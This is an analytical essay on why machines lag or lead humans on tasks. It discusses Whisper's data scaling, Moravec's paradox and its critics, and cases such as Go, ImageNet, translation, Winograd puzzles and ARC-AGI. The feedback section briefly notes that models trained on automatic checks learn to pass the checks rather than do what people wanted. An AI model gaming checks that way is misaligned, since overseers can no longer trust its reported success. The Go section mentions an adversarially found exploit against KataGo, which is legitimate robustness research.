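| 3,405 | 30.5% | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 7.9 |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 13.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 24.8 |

Someone with only the first 3,405 hours of recordings would have concluded that this network could not translate speech, but it learned to do so from more recordings. This is the best evidence here for the resource view because Radford and colleagues kept the method the same, whereas methods and resources changed together in the history of chess and speech recognition.

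On 25 varied recordings, four human transcription services did better than the full-sized Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, concludes that large, varied datasets can be a powerful substitute for carefully prepared data and complicated training goals.

### How much speech does a listener need?

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, estimated that a ten-year-old has heard around 10,000 hours of speech, roughly a seventieth as much. Whisper's recordings are nearly 14 times as long as even the child's total waking time, which is about 50,000 hours.

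Moore estimated how much speech the recognisers of his day would need to match a human listener. In published results for broadcast news, he found that each tenfold increase in recordings lowered the error rate by about the same number of percentage points. In one series, going from 8 hours to 140 cut the error rate from 26.4% to 21.0%, or about 4.3 points per tenfold increase. At that pace, a thousand times more recordings would bring the error rate down to 8%, and getting it near zero would take about 10 million hours. Based on another set of results, the estimate was between 600,000 and 800,000 hours. With 10,000 hours of speech, the amount a ten-year-old has heard, machines would still get 10% to 20% of the words wrong.

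These are long extrapolations from small data sets, and near-zero error is a stricter target than human accuracy. Moore concluded that more data alone would not be enough and that the field needed methods that learn more from each hour of speech. He was right that the methods would change, but developers also obtained the huge quantities of data he thought unrealistic. Whisper's training data fall within his range. A later version, Whisper large-v3, was trained on more than 500 years of nonstop speech (over 4 million hours), according to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared it with native British listeners in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*. It did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it tied with them.

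The raw seventyfold comparison exaggerates the gap between Whisper and a child, though the method may still lack something. Of Whisper's 680,000 hours, 117,000 are in other languages and 125,000 are for translation, which leaves 438,000 hours of English transcription, or about 44 times what the child has heard. The smaller training runs narrow the gap further. If the sample of 13,621 hours had the same mix, it contained about 8,800 hours of English, a little less than a ten-year-old has heard. The network trained on it got 14.4% of the words wrong, compared with 9.9% for the same network trained on all the data. With roughly a child's amount of English, it therefore made about 45% more errors, a clear deficit but a much smaller one than the seventyfold difference in hours suggests.

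The child and the machine also learn under different conditions. Nobody gives a child transcripts, and Moore thought this makes the child's task considerably harder. But the child sees what people are talking about, can ask questions, and starts with a brain prepared by evolution. Whisper also had to learn spelling and punctuation from the same recordings.

Even after these corrections, people learn more from each hour of English, so the method does lack efficiency. This matters most where recordings are scarce. Whisper's 117,000 hours of non-English transcription cover 96 languages, an average of about 1,200 hours each, roughly what a two-year-old has heard. Trained on all the data, the medium-sized network still got 29.2% of the words wrong in other languages. An inefficient learner can reach human level in English and stay well below it in a language with few recordings, or in robotics,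 where examples are even scarcer.

### Cheap and reliable feedback

A program can also learn from its own attempts if it gets feedback on which ones were good. In reinforcement learning, the program makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times. According to Erdil, the cost of these scores partly determines how hard a task is to automate.

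Work in mathematics and programming is inexpensive to score because a computer can compare a final answer with the known one, check a formal proof line by line, or run a program against its tests. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program that plays against itself can produce as many scored examples as the computing budget allows.

Cheap, reliable feedback is much scarcer in legal judgment. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent, scoring a million attempts costs $1,000. If a lawyer who charges $200 an hour spends half an hour on each attempt, the total is $100 million. The lawyer's scores are also less reliable, because another lawyer may disagree. A court's ruling can take years, and nobody can rerun the case with a different argument to see whether it would have won. Some legal questions can be checked cheaply, such as whether a cited case exists or when a deadline falls.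 The resource view predicts faster progress on those questions than on advice about whether to settle.

A model trained with automatic checks learns to pass them, which may not be the same as doing what people wanted. Some of the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs, and training on such tests would penalize a model for correct work. The effect of feedback is also hard to separate from the other explanations. Mathematics and coding are recent skills in evolutionary terms, and there are also plenty of examples of code to train on, so success in these areas doesn't show which advantage mattered most.

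### Predictions made in advance

The main objection to the resource view is that it can explain any stall after the fact. Computing power and data have grown almost continuously, so when a machine finally succeeds at a task, it has more of both than the machines that failed before it. If a task remains unsolved, a defender can always say that it needs still more. Testing the view therefore requires checking what its supporters predicted beforehand.

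| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: $1 million buys computing power equal to a brain's by about 1986 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1998: home computers reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 | Roughly right, if a graphics card's calculations count as instructions |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI in 2029, from brain estimates and the falling price of computing | Open |
| Erdil, 2025: AI reaches human level early in scientific reasoning and later in perception and movement | Right so far for mathematics |

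Moravec's first forecast was far off. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, but in 1998 he still rated supercomputers that cost tens of millions of dollars at a few per cent of a brain. His second forecast has been more accurate, although he lost confidence in it. In 2009 he thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years because cost reductions had slowed, according to Grace (2015), who knew of no evidence for such a slowdown. The fastest graphics cards for home computers now do about 100 trillion calculations a second, or about 100 million MIPS if each calculation is loosely counted as one instruction.

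In 1998 Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would match human abilities. He pictured these abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about 50 years. Physical skills have come late, as he predicted, but chatbots could hold a conversation long before robots could do a plumber's work.

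So the view's supporters have some record of predicting progress, though they have been better at predicting its direction than its dates. The objection applies least when someone names the scarce resource and the amount needed, as Moore did with hours of speech. Researchers can then keep the method fixed and add more of that resource, as in the Whisper experiment. If results keep improving, a shortage of that resource was limiting progress. If they level off well below human level, supporters have to name another shortage or admit that the method is at fault.

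Erdil accepts that on many tasks machines now lack the brain's methods more than its computing power or data. But he thinks more computing power can lead to better methods, because researchers find methods by running experiments. He assumes that finding a method to beat the brain's takes between 10^30 operations, roughly the most the field could have used so far, and 10^45, his ceiling for all the useful computation evolution could have done. If every power of ten in between is equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 and gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computation. The result depends heavily on spreading the odds evenly over 15 powers of ten. McCarthy would have rejected that step, since he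 doubted that any amount of computing power could guarantee the missing ideas.

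## The view that no general rule separates easy tasks from hard ones

The evolutionary view is meant to explain why machines struggle with what people find easy and excel at what people find hard, but Arvind Narayanan thinks there may be no such pattern to explain. In January 2026 he argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox, although leading AI researchers repeat it as fact. A few weeks earlier, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, had presented it as fact. Its examples were programs that beat champions at chess and Go but could not move the pieces, and language models that solve olympiad mathematics but cannot write down the answer with a pencil.

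These examples are fair but hand-picked. Narayanan says a real test would involve rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plotting one rating against the other. The result would depend heavily on which tasks were in the sample.

### How choosing tasks can create the paradox

Narayanan sorts tasks into four cells.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
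| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is, tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered ancient scripts |

He argues that AI researchers find only two of these cells interesting. Soccer attracts them because people show it can be done and machines still do it badly. Web search attracts investment because it makes people more productive. Programmers solve thousands of tasks like tic-tac-toe without anyone noticing. Serious researchers tend to avoid problems where nobody makes progress.

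A simple calculation shows how much the choice of tasks matters. If 100 tasks are split evenly among the four cells, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines, and the correlation between them is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Dropping 20 tasks from each of the two dull cells (easy for both and hard for both) leaves 60. If each dull cell holds a tasks and each interesting cell (easy for one and hard for the other) holds b, the correlation is (a² − b²)/(a + b)², which simplifies to (a − b)/(a + b). With a = 5 and b = 25, the correlation is −20/30, or about −0.67. Anyone who studied only those 60 tasks would find strong support for the paradox, but all of it would come from how the tasks were chosen.

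Dropping dull tasks, meaning those that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, can reverse a real correlation. Suppose 40 tasks are easy for both, 40 are hard for both, 10 are hard only for people, and 10 are hard only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then +0.6. Dropping four fifths of the dull tasks leaves 8 in each of the first two groups and changes the correlation to −0.11.

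A reader who commented on AI as Normal Technology, the site that published the essay, replied that nobody meant the paradox to cover every task. That is a reasonable defence, since a pattern can be useful even if it holds only among the tasks people care about. Of the 30 tasks in the set of 60 that are easy for people, 25 are hard for machines, so the paradox holds for 83% of them. But cutting the 100 tasks to 60 relied on knowing how hard each task was for machines, which is what a forecaster wants to find out about a new task. Without that knowledge, the forecaster has to use the full 100, where the paradox is right half the time.

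An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, made the same argument as Narayanan. It holds that people remember the surprising cases and forget the rest, and it expects little or no overall correlation between how hard tasks are for humans and for AI. It lists protein folding among the tasks that are hard for both. One reply pointed out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, now seems to fail mainly on cases that are also extremely hard for experts or unknown to them. Which tasks are hard for AI can therefore change within a few years.

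The arithmetic proves that selection could produce the paradox, but not that it did. Neither essay counts tasks, and any count would be somewhat arbitrary, because soccer could be one task or a hundred. The criticism also applies more to the popular slogan than to Moravec's argument, which was about evolutionarily old skills and allowed for tasks that are hard for both humans and machines. Stock prices are therefore not a counterexample to his argument, and neither is tic-tac-toe, which evolution didn't prepare anyone to play. Of the examples in the table, only judging brightness is an old skill that is easy for machines.

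### What Newell called a myth

Doubts about the contrast predate Moravec's book. In a history of the field's disputes, Allen Newell (1983) called it a "myth" and traced it to a split among researchers in the late 1950s. One group described intelligence with continuous quantities, such as the strength of signals in a network, and worked on recognising letters, speech and images. The other wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. By 1965 these were separate fields, mostly in separate university departments, and only the second was AI. In 1971 AI's international conference decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

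AI researchers regarded recognition as intellectually trivial compared with problem-solving. According to Newell, this attitude led to the myth that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate, while the abilities people share with other animals were very hard to automate. In this myth, problem-solving was an add-on to recognition, which was the foundation of intelligence.

Newell doesn't say outright why the belief was wrong, but his history suggests a reason. Each group worked on the tasks that best suited its own methods, so comparing their progress also meant comparing their methods. The tasks also overlapped, because seeing involved some reasoning. A 1965 program for recognising solid blocks, for example, had to divide a scene into parts and draw inferences from a model of what the scene could contain.

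This explains where the belief came from better than it refutes it. AI laboratories took up vision and robotics themselves after 1965, but their robots still lagged far behind their reasoning programs.

### Closed and open domains

Narayanan draws his own distinction, between closed domains such as chess, which have a complete set of fixed rules, and open domains such as law, where situations arise that no rule anticipates. Moravec's examples of successful machine reasoning included STRIPS, a program from around 1970 that planned tasks such as stacking blocks. Programs of this kind failed when people applied them to real problems, and Narayanan sees the same weakness in Watson, IBM's later question-answering system. Reasoning in open domains takes common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox themselves consider hard for machines. So he thinks it was a mistake to conclude that reasoning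 in general is easy for machines.

He suggests two limits that have nothing to do with biology. One is the lack of reliable, easy-to-get feedback in fields like law. The other is the state of human knowledge, since a medical system can't reason from facts that nobody has discovered. Both limits also apply to human experts, which is part of why he calls superhuman reasoning a myth.

"Closed is easy, open is hard" is a general rule too, though, and it has exceptions in both directions. Go is as closed as chess, but machines took 19 more years to beat a top player. Ordinary photographs and noisy speech are open, since anything can turn up in them, and machines now handle both well. Another reader on AI as Normal Technology proposed a related rule based on information, arguing that 32 bytes can describe a chessboard while no amount of storage can fully describe a flower. By the same method, a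 Go board takes about 72 bytes, and a little more than twice the information hardly explains the 19-year gap.

The availability of feedback fits AI's record better. Photographs and speech are open, but people can label them, and a computer can then check a program's answers against the labels. Narayanan put more weight on feedback in a conference talk in the summer of 2026. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he describes AI as still much better at tasks whose results someone can verify than at tasks, such as creative work, where nobody agrees on a test. Mathematical results can be verified, even though finding a proof can take great originality.

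Narayanan warns that Moravec's paradox gives false comfort about robots. People cited computer vision as proof of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but lacked suitable chips. He thinks a similar breakthrough in robotics could come at any time, so he favors preparing for it over trying to predict it.

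He advises preparing for technology that is clearly on its way, because new inventions spread slowly. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, which gave governments plenty of time to plan for drivers who would lose work. Factories took 40 years to reorganise around electric power. In his talk he estimates that organisations will need decades to adapt to AI, and says that even software companies have barely started.

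A third reader asked how anyone could know which technology is sure to come, given that investors had recently been abandoning driverless cars. Narayanan's advice does require a forecast, but an easier one than predicting when a breakthrough will come. It also assumes that adoption will stay slow, and he acknowledges that self-improving AI systems might change that.

### More than one scale of difficulty

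A reply to the forum post suggests how the paradox and its critics could both be right. Difficulty may have many separate scales, each covering a huge range, with people occupying only a narrow band of each. In the reply's example, recognising objects and manipulating symbols each have a scale from 0 to 10, where each step is a tenfold increase. People might find level 8 easy and level 9 difficult when recognising objects, but find level 0.5 (3 items to keep track of) easy and level 1.5 (30 items) very difficult when manipulating symbols.

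A machine at level 5 on both scales would fail every visual task that people find easy and solve every symbolic problem that people find very difficult. Yet within each scale, whatever is harder for people is also harder for the machine. If this account is right, tasks of one kind should have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, and the paradox should appear only when comparing tasks of different kinds.

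Recent studies support the first half of that prediction. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard individual puzzles were for people and for three AI models, within five families such as mazes and Sudoku. The average correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were similar, from 0.60 to 0.72. A puzzle's difficulty for people therefore predicted its difficulty for one model about as well as its difficulty for another model did. Correlations varied a lot between families, falling as low as 0.15 for people and Gemini on arithmetic puzzles. *HUME* (2025), which covers text tasks in several languages, reports a correlation of 0.52 across 19 task-language pairs.

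Results are mixed across kinds of task. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six kinds of test designed for children. Tests that were harder for the children were generally harder for the models too, and the agreement was closer for the better models. The clear exception was mental rotation, in which a child decides which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is its mirror image. Every model did about as well as guessing on this test.

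*CogToM* (2026), a test of how well models understand other minds, found a similar exception. Most of its tasks were about as hard for models as for people, but models scored below 30% on some perception tasks where two human experts always agreed on the answer. Their agreement shows that the questions were clear, but not necessarily that they were easy.

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best support for the paradox. It tested 230 models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, ordered by when children acquire them. The models did worse on early abilities, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists, than on later ones, such as working out how a mechanism moves. Performance also improved less with model size on the early abilities. People did well on abilities from every stage, so the result concerns when children learn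 an ability rather than how hard adults find it. The models are also old by late 2026 standards.

### A list of tasks fixed in advance

All these researchers chose their own tasks, so Narayanan could object that selection still affects their results. An obvious remedy is to use a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose, such as the US Department of Labor's O\*NET, which describes the tasks that make up each occupation.

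In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored about 19,000 tasks on four factors taken largely from Erdil's account of the paradox: how much people differ at the task, how much data exists, how much tacit knowledge it needs and how far the brain's methods surpass a machine's. Management, technical and scientific jobs came out as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest. The ranking matches Erdil's predictions but doesn't test them, because three AI models assigned the scores by following instructions based on the theory, and nobody checked whether a machine could do the tasks.

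Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They turned more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks into written assignments, gave them to 41 language models and had experienced workers rate the answers more than 60,000 times. The workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without editing. When a task took people ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points. Tasks that took people longer were thus slightly harder for the models too, the opposite of what the slogan suggests. In the research group METR's earlier measurements on software and research tasks, the odds of success fell far more steeply with task length.

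| Field of work | Answers usable without edits |
|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% |
| Management | 56.0% |
| Legal | 49.8% |

Maintenance and management are in the opposite order from Schaal's ranking. The main reason is probably that Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks where a language model could save time, which removed purely physical work. A model can write a good maintenance report without being able to fix a boiler. Law came last, as Narayanan might have expected, but that result is based on only 600 ratings.

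Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Another reader of Narayanan's essay complained that "hard" can mean difficult to learn, laborious or unpleasant, and that the hours a task takes mainly reflect how laborious it is. A better test would keep the physical tasks and have people rate each task's difficulty before anyone tried it on a machine.

Even a list of paid work is subject to selection. Employers stop paying people for easy tasks once machines do them cheaply, and they can't hire anyone for tasks that nobody can do. A current list of jobs therefore leaves out many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and many that are hard for both. For that reason alone, it could show a negative correlation between human and machine difficulty. Adding an old list would help with the first gap, since one from 1950 would include elevator operators.

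## Does closing a gap require general intelligence?

Machines have now caught up with people on several tasks that experts once called AI-complete or described in similar terms. Go, interpreting photographs, translation, pronoun puzzles and the ARC-AGI puzzles are famous cases rather than a random sample. The selection bias matters less here than it did for Moravec's paradox, because a single narrow program that does a task proves that the task did not need general intelligence.

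Some people claim that closing a gap requires general intelligence. In the strict form of this claim, any machine that does the task is generally intelligent. In the loose form, some tasks draw on so much knowledge of the world that a machine able to do one of them will be able to do many others. A program that plays Go and does nothing else contradicts both forms. A language model that translates, writes code and answers questions fits the loose form, but people who disagree about whether it is generally intelligent will also disagree about whether it fits the strict form.

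### Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. The reporter, George Johnson, wrote that such a win would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as human intelligence.

Hut had reasons for his forecast. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player has about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. A chess program can roughly judge a position by counting the pieces, but nobody had found a comparable formula for Go.

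*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. They took another 30 years to become superhuman, but for much of that time they improved slowly rather than stalling. In 1997 the best program needed a head start of eleven stones against a child. From 2006, programmers had their programs play out thousands of partly random games from a position and favour the moves that won most often. In 2013 one of these programs, Crazy Stone, beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start.

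Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the search and added neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win. It beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, about twenty years after Hut's estimate of a hundred. The match against Ke lasted only three games, so Grace also considers a later version, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, or odds of about 8 to 1. If odds multiply from one opponent to the next, as they do in chess ratings, the later version would have been about Ke's equal even if Ke had been an 8-to-1 favourite against the May version.

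AlphaGo could play only Go. Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi, but Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that he knew of no use for either program outside board games. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and combined it with a language model to prove math olympiad problems. The method was thus much broader than the program, although each new use needed its own training and a computer that could check the results.

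Even KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any professional, had a weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against it by encircling its stones in a way that researchers had discovered by training another program to beat KataGo. A person of KataGo's strength would have seen the danger. Chollet describes a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

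### Photographs

People have both underestimated and overestimated the difficulty of machine vision. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned for students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. By the 1990s the Jargon File listed human-level vision as AI-complete, meaning that solving it would require human-level general intelligence.

The usual test of image recognition is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand categories, where the test-taker gets five guesses for each picture. To find out how ordinary people do, researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, took the test themselves and asked some friends to take it, making five people in all. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares their results with those of programs and a trained annotator.

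| Player | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Best program, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Untrained people (median of five) | 19% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% |
| Better of two trained annotators | 5.1% |
| Microsoft's ResNet, 2015 | 4.5% |

AI Impacts counts more than 14 years from a 1998 neural network to the level of an untrained person, and three more to the level of a trained one. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses different thresholds and starts from the first ImageNet contest, in 2010. It counts three years to reach about twice the human error rate and two more to match the human rate. The 14-year figure depends on which program counts as the first attempt, so it is a poor guide to how hard vision was.

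The three years have a different problem. About 120 of the thousand categories are breeds of dog. The trained annotators practised on a few hundred pictures, which taught them the list of categories but can hardly have made them better at seeing. So the difference between 19% and 5.1% mostly measures how well a person knows the list, and a machine that learns from more than a million labelled pictures has an advantage there. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that people mostly made errors because they confused similar categories or didn't know a category existed, while the program made errors on pictures that required context or abstract understanding. Also, about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

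Programs that beat people on ImageNet therefore still lacked human-level vision. In 2019 researchers at MIT photographed household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, and the accuracy of leading programs fell by 40% to 45% on these pictures. Defenders of AI-completeness can fairly say that ImageNet never tested vision in Shapiro's broad sense of interpreting a scene. But recognising objects in photographs was a large part of what had looked so hard, and neural networks learned to do it from labelled examples, using fast graphics chips. Engineers soon retrained the same networks to read medical scans and spot pedestrians, and AlphaGo's networks processed the Go board as a small image, though none of these programs could hold a conversation.

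**Crossing the human range.** AI Impacts (2020) collected similar figures for other games. The poker figure below comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | superhuman | about 50 |
| English draughts | beginner | superhuman | over 30 |
| Go | beginner | superhuman | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 |
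| Poker (two players, fixed bets) | above average | superhuman | 18 |
| ImageNet | untrained | trained | 3 |

ImageNet, the apparent exception in the table, is weak evidence that machines cross the human range faster in vision than in games. Its human range runs from people who had just seen the test to people who had practised on a few hundred pictures, and a chess player who has practised that much is still a beginner.

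### Translation

In 1954 a team from IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate a few dozen Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought translation in important fields might be practical within three to five years. Richard Friedberg of IBM was more cautious. In a 1958 passage that Chollet quotes, he wrote that to automate translation, imaginative mathematics, the practice of a profession or the running of an organisation, people would have to either reduce these activities to an exact science or build a machine that did not need exact instructions. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that good translation required knowledge of the world that no program could have.

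In 1966, a US government committee known as ALPAC found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and it saw no prospect of a useful system. American funding then largely stopped for about a decade, so the slow progress of the 1970s is weak evidence about how hard translation is. One success of those years was METEO, which the Canadian government used from 1977 to translate weather forecasts, but forecasts use a tiny vocabulary and METEO was useless for anything else.

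Translation then took Friedberg's second route. Around 1990, IBM researchers had a computer use the records of the Canadian parliament to work out which French words match which English ones. In 2016 Google moved to neural networks, which in its own tests cut errors on simple, isolated sentences by 60%. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its system matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then had professionals re-evaluate that system's output. The judges had no clear preference between machine and human for accuracy when they saw one sentence at a time, but they preferred the human translation when they read whole articles.

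The systems of 2016 to 2018 could only translate, and they had already closed most of the gap on single sentences, more than sixty years after the Georgetown demonstration. That is evidence against both forms of AI-completeness. The remaining gap was mostly in using context, such as knowing from an earlier sentence which kind of pen is meant, and broad language models had an advantage there. In 2024, general chatbots were among the best systems for most language pairs in the main annual translation contest.

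In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind these chatbots and nearly all other language models. They had built it to translate, and the only other task in their paper was analysing the grammar of English sentences. So engineers did not need general intelligence to improve translation, and the design they produced later made much broader systems possible.

### Pronoun puzzles

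The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a better test of intelligence than Turing's. Each puzzle is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "big". The solver has to say what "it" refers to. This difference changes the answer, so a program that relies only on which words occur together should do no better than guessing.

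Translating a sentence can require solving one of these puzzles. "Trophy" is masculine in French and "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to work out which one "it" refers to before choosing between "il" and "elle". If translation and pronoun puzzles both need common sense, progress on one should come with progress on the other.

Programs stayed near chance for seven years. The first score above chance on the original 285 examples was 57.1%, in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Guessing on 285 two-way questions gives 50%, with a standard error of 3 points, so that score was only a little better than luck. In 2019 a version of the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1%. People score between about 92% and 96%, depending on the study. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues attribute the challenge's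 defeat to systems that first learned from large amounts of text and then practised on puzzles of this kind. Davis and another co-author, Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the challenge.

But at least part of RoBERTa's success on the original puzzles came from patterns that the puzzles' writers had not noticed, rather than from common sense. The researchers who got the 90.1% also built WinoGrande, a larger set of about 44,000 puzzles, and removed the ones that a program could solve from word associations. On that set RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that the original test shared a weakness with Turing's, since a machine could pass it without the intelligence it was meant to reveal. Researchers had suggested making the solver explain its answers, but questions that require explanations are much harder to write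 and grade. The challenge was popular because it was easy to score, but the same simple format made it easier to pass by a shortcut.

The shortcut explanation has become less convincing as models have improved. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples. Three years earlier, GPT-3 had solved about 88% of the original puzzles without being trained specifically for them. It also translated French into English about as well as dedicated systems, again without specific training, though it was much worse at translating English into French.

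The best evidence for the loose form of AI-completeness is that a model trained to predict text on every subject gained both abilities, along with many others. The evidence goes against the strict form, because RoBERTa could not hold a conversation and few people would have called GPT-3 generally intelligent.

Even the loose form of the claim has only partial support. After about 2019, the laboratories put most of their language research into broad models, so a broad model was likely to be the first to succeed at any language task, whether or not the task required one. Translation is the better test because researchers had tried hard with narrow systems first. Those systems closed most of the gap.

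### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test that he hoped no narrow system could pass. A person needs general ability to learn to play chess well, but a program can get the same skill from its programmers' knowledge or from unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, no level of skill at one fixed task can prove intelligence.

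In his 2019 Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, every puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. A rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. One wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. The puzzles require no language, and the only knowledge they require is of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet considers close to innate. Some puzzles stay secret so that developers can't solve them in advance.

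Chollet reported that people could solve every puzzle, but this meant that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each one. The average person does worse. The human average on ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version, is 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

Programs made slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. During 2024, the best score in its annual contest rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to the organiser, ARC Prize (2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was faster. The winning contest entry of 2025 scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By the end of that year, a system built on commercial language models and run outside the contest's computing limits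 had reportedly passed the human average.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

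ARC Prize's *Results* lists the latest models' scores on all three versions. The last column comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, as listed | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
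| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | not given |

The gap between the last two columns comes from memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the maker's own software, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the company's low scores to this difference. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8%, although it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary that month, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the 7.8% "scandalous". Part of what looked like an inability to learn new games arose because the test setup made the model forget its earlier reasoning. This wasn't the only cause, since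 GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the standard setup two months later.

Small specialised programs can solve a surprising share of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2 (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Case and Danger solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Faisal reports 36% for a network with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. All of these scores are well below the human average of 60%.

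The systems that passed it and have published their methods rely on broad models. The 2026 contest winner solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top-ranked entry, in which copies of an open language model write programs, test them on the examples and revise them. On the public leaderboards, this entry scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices rather than any single component, which casts some doubt on the idea that one missing ingredient had been holding machines back.

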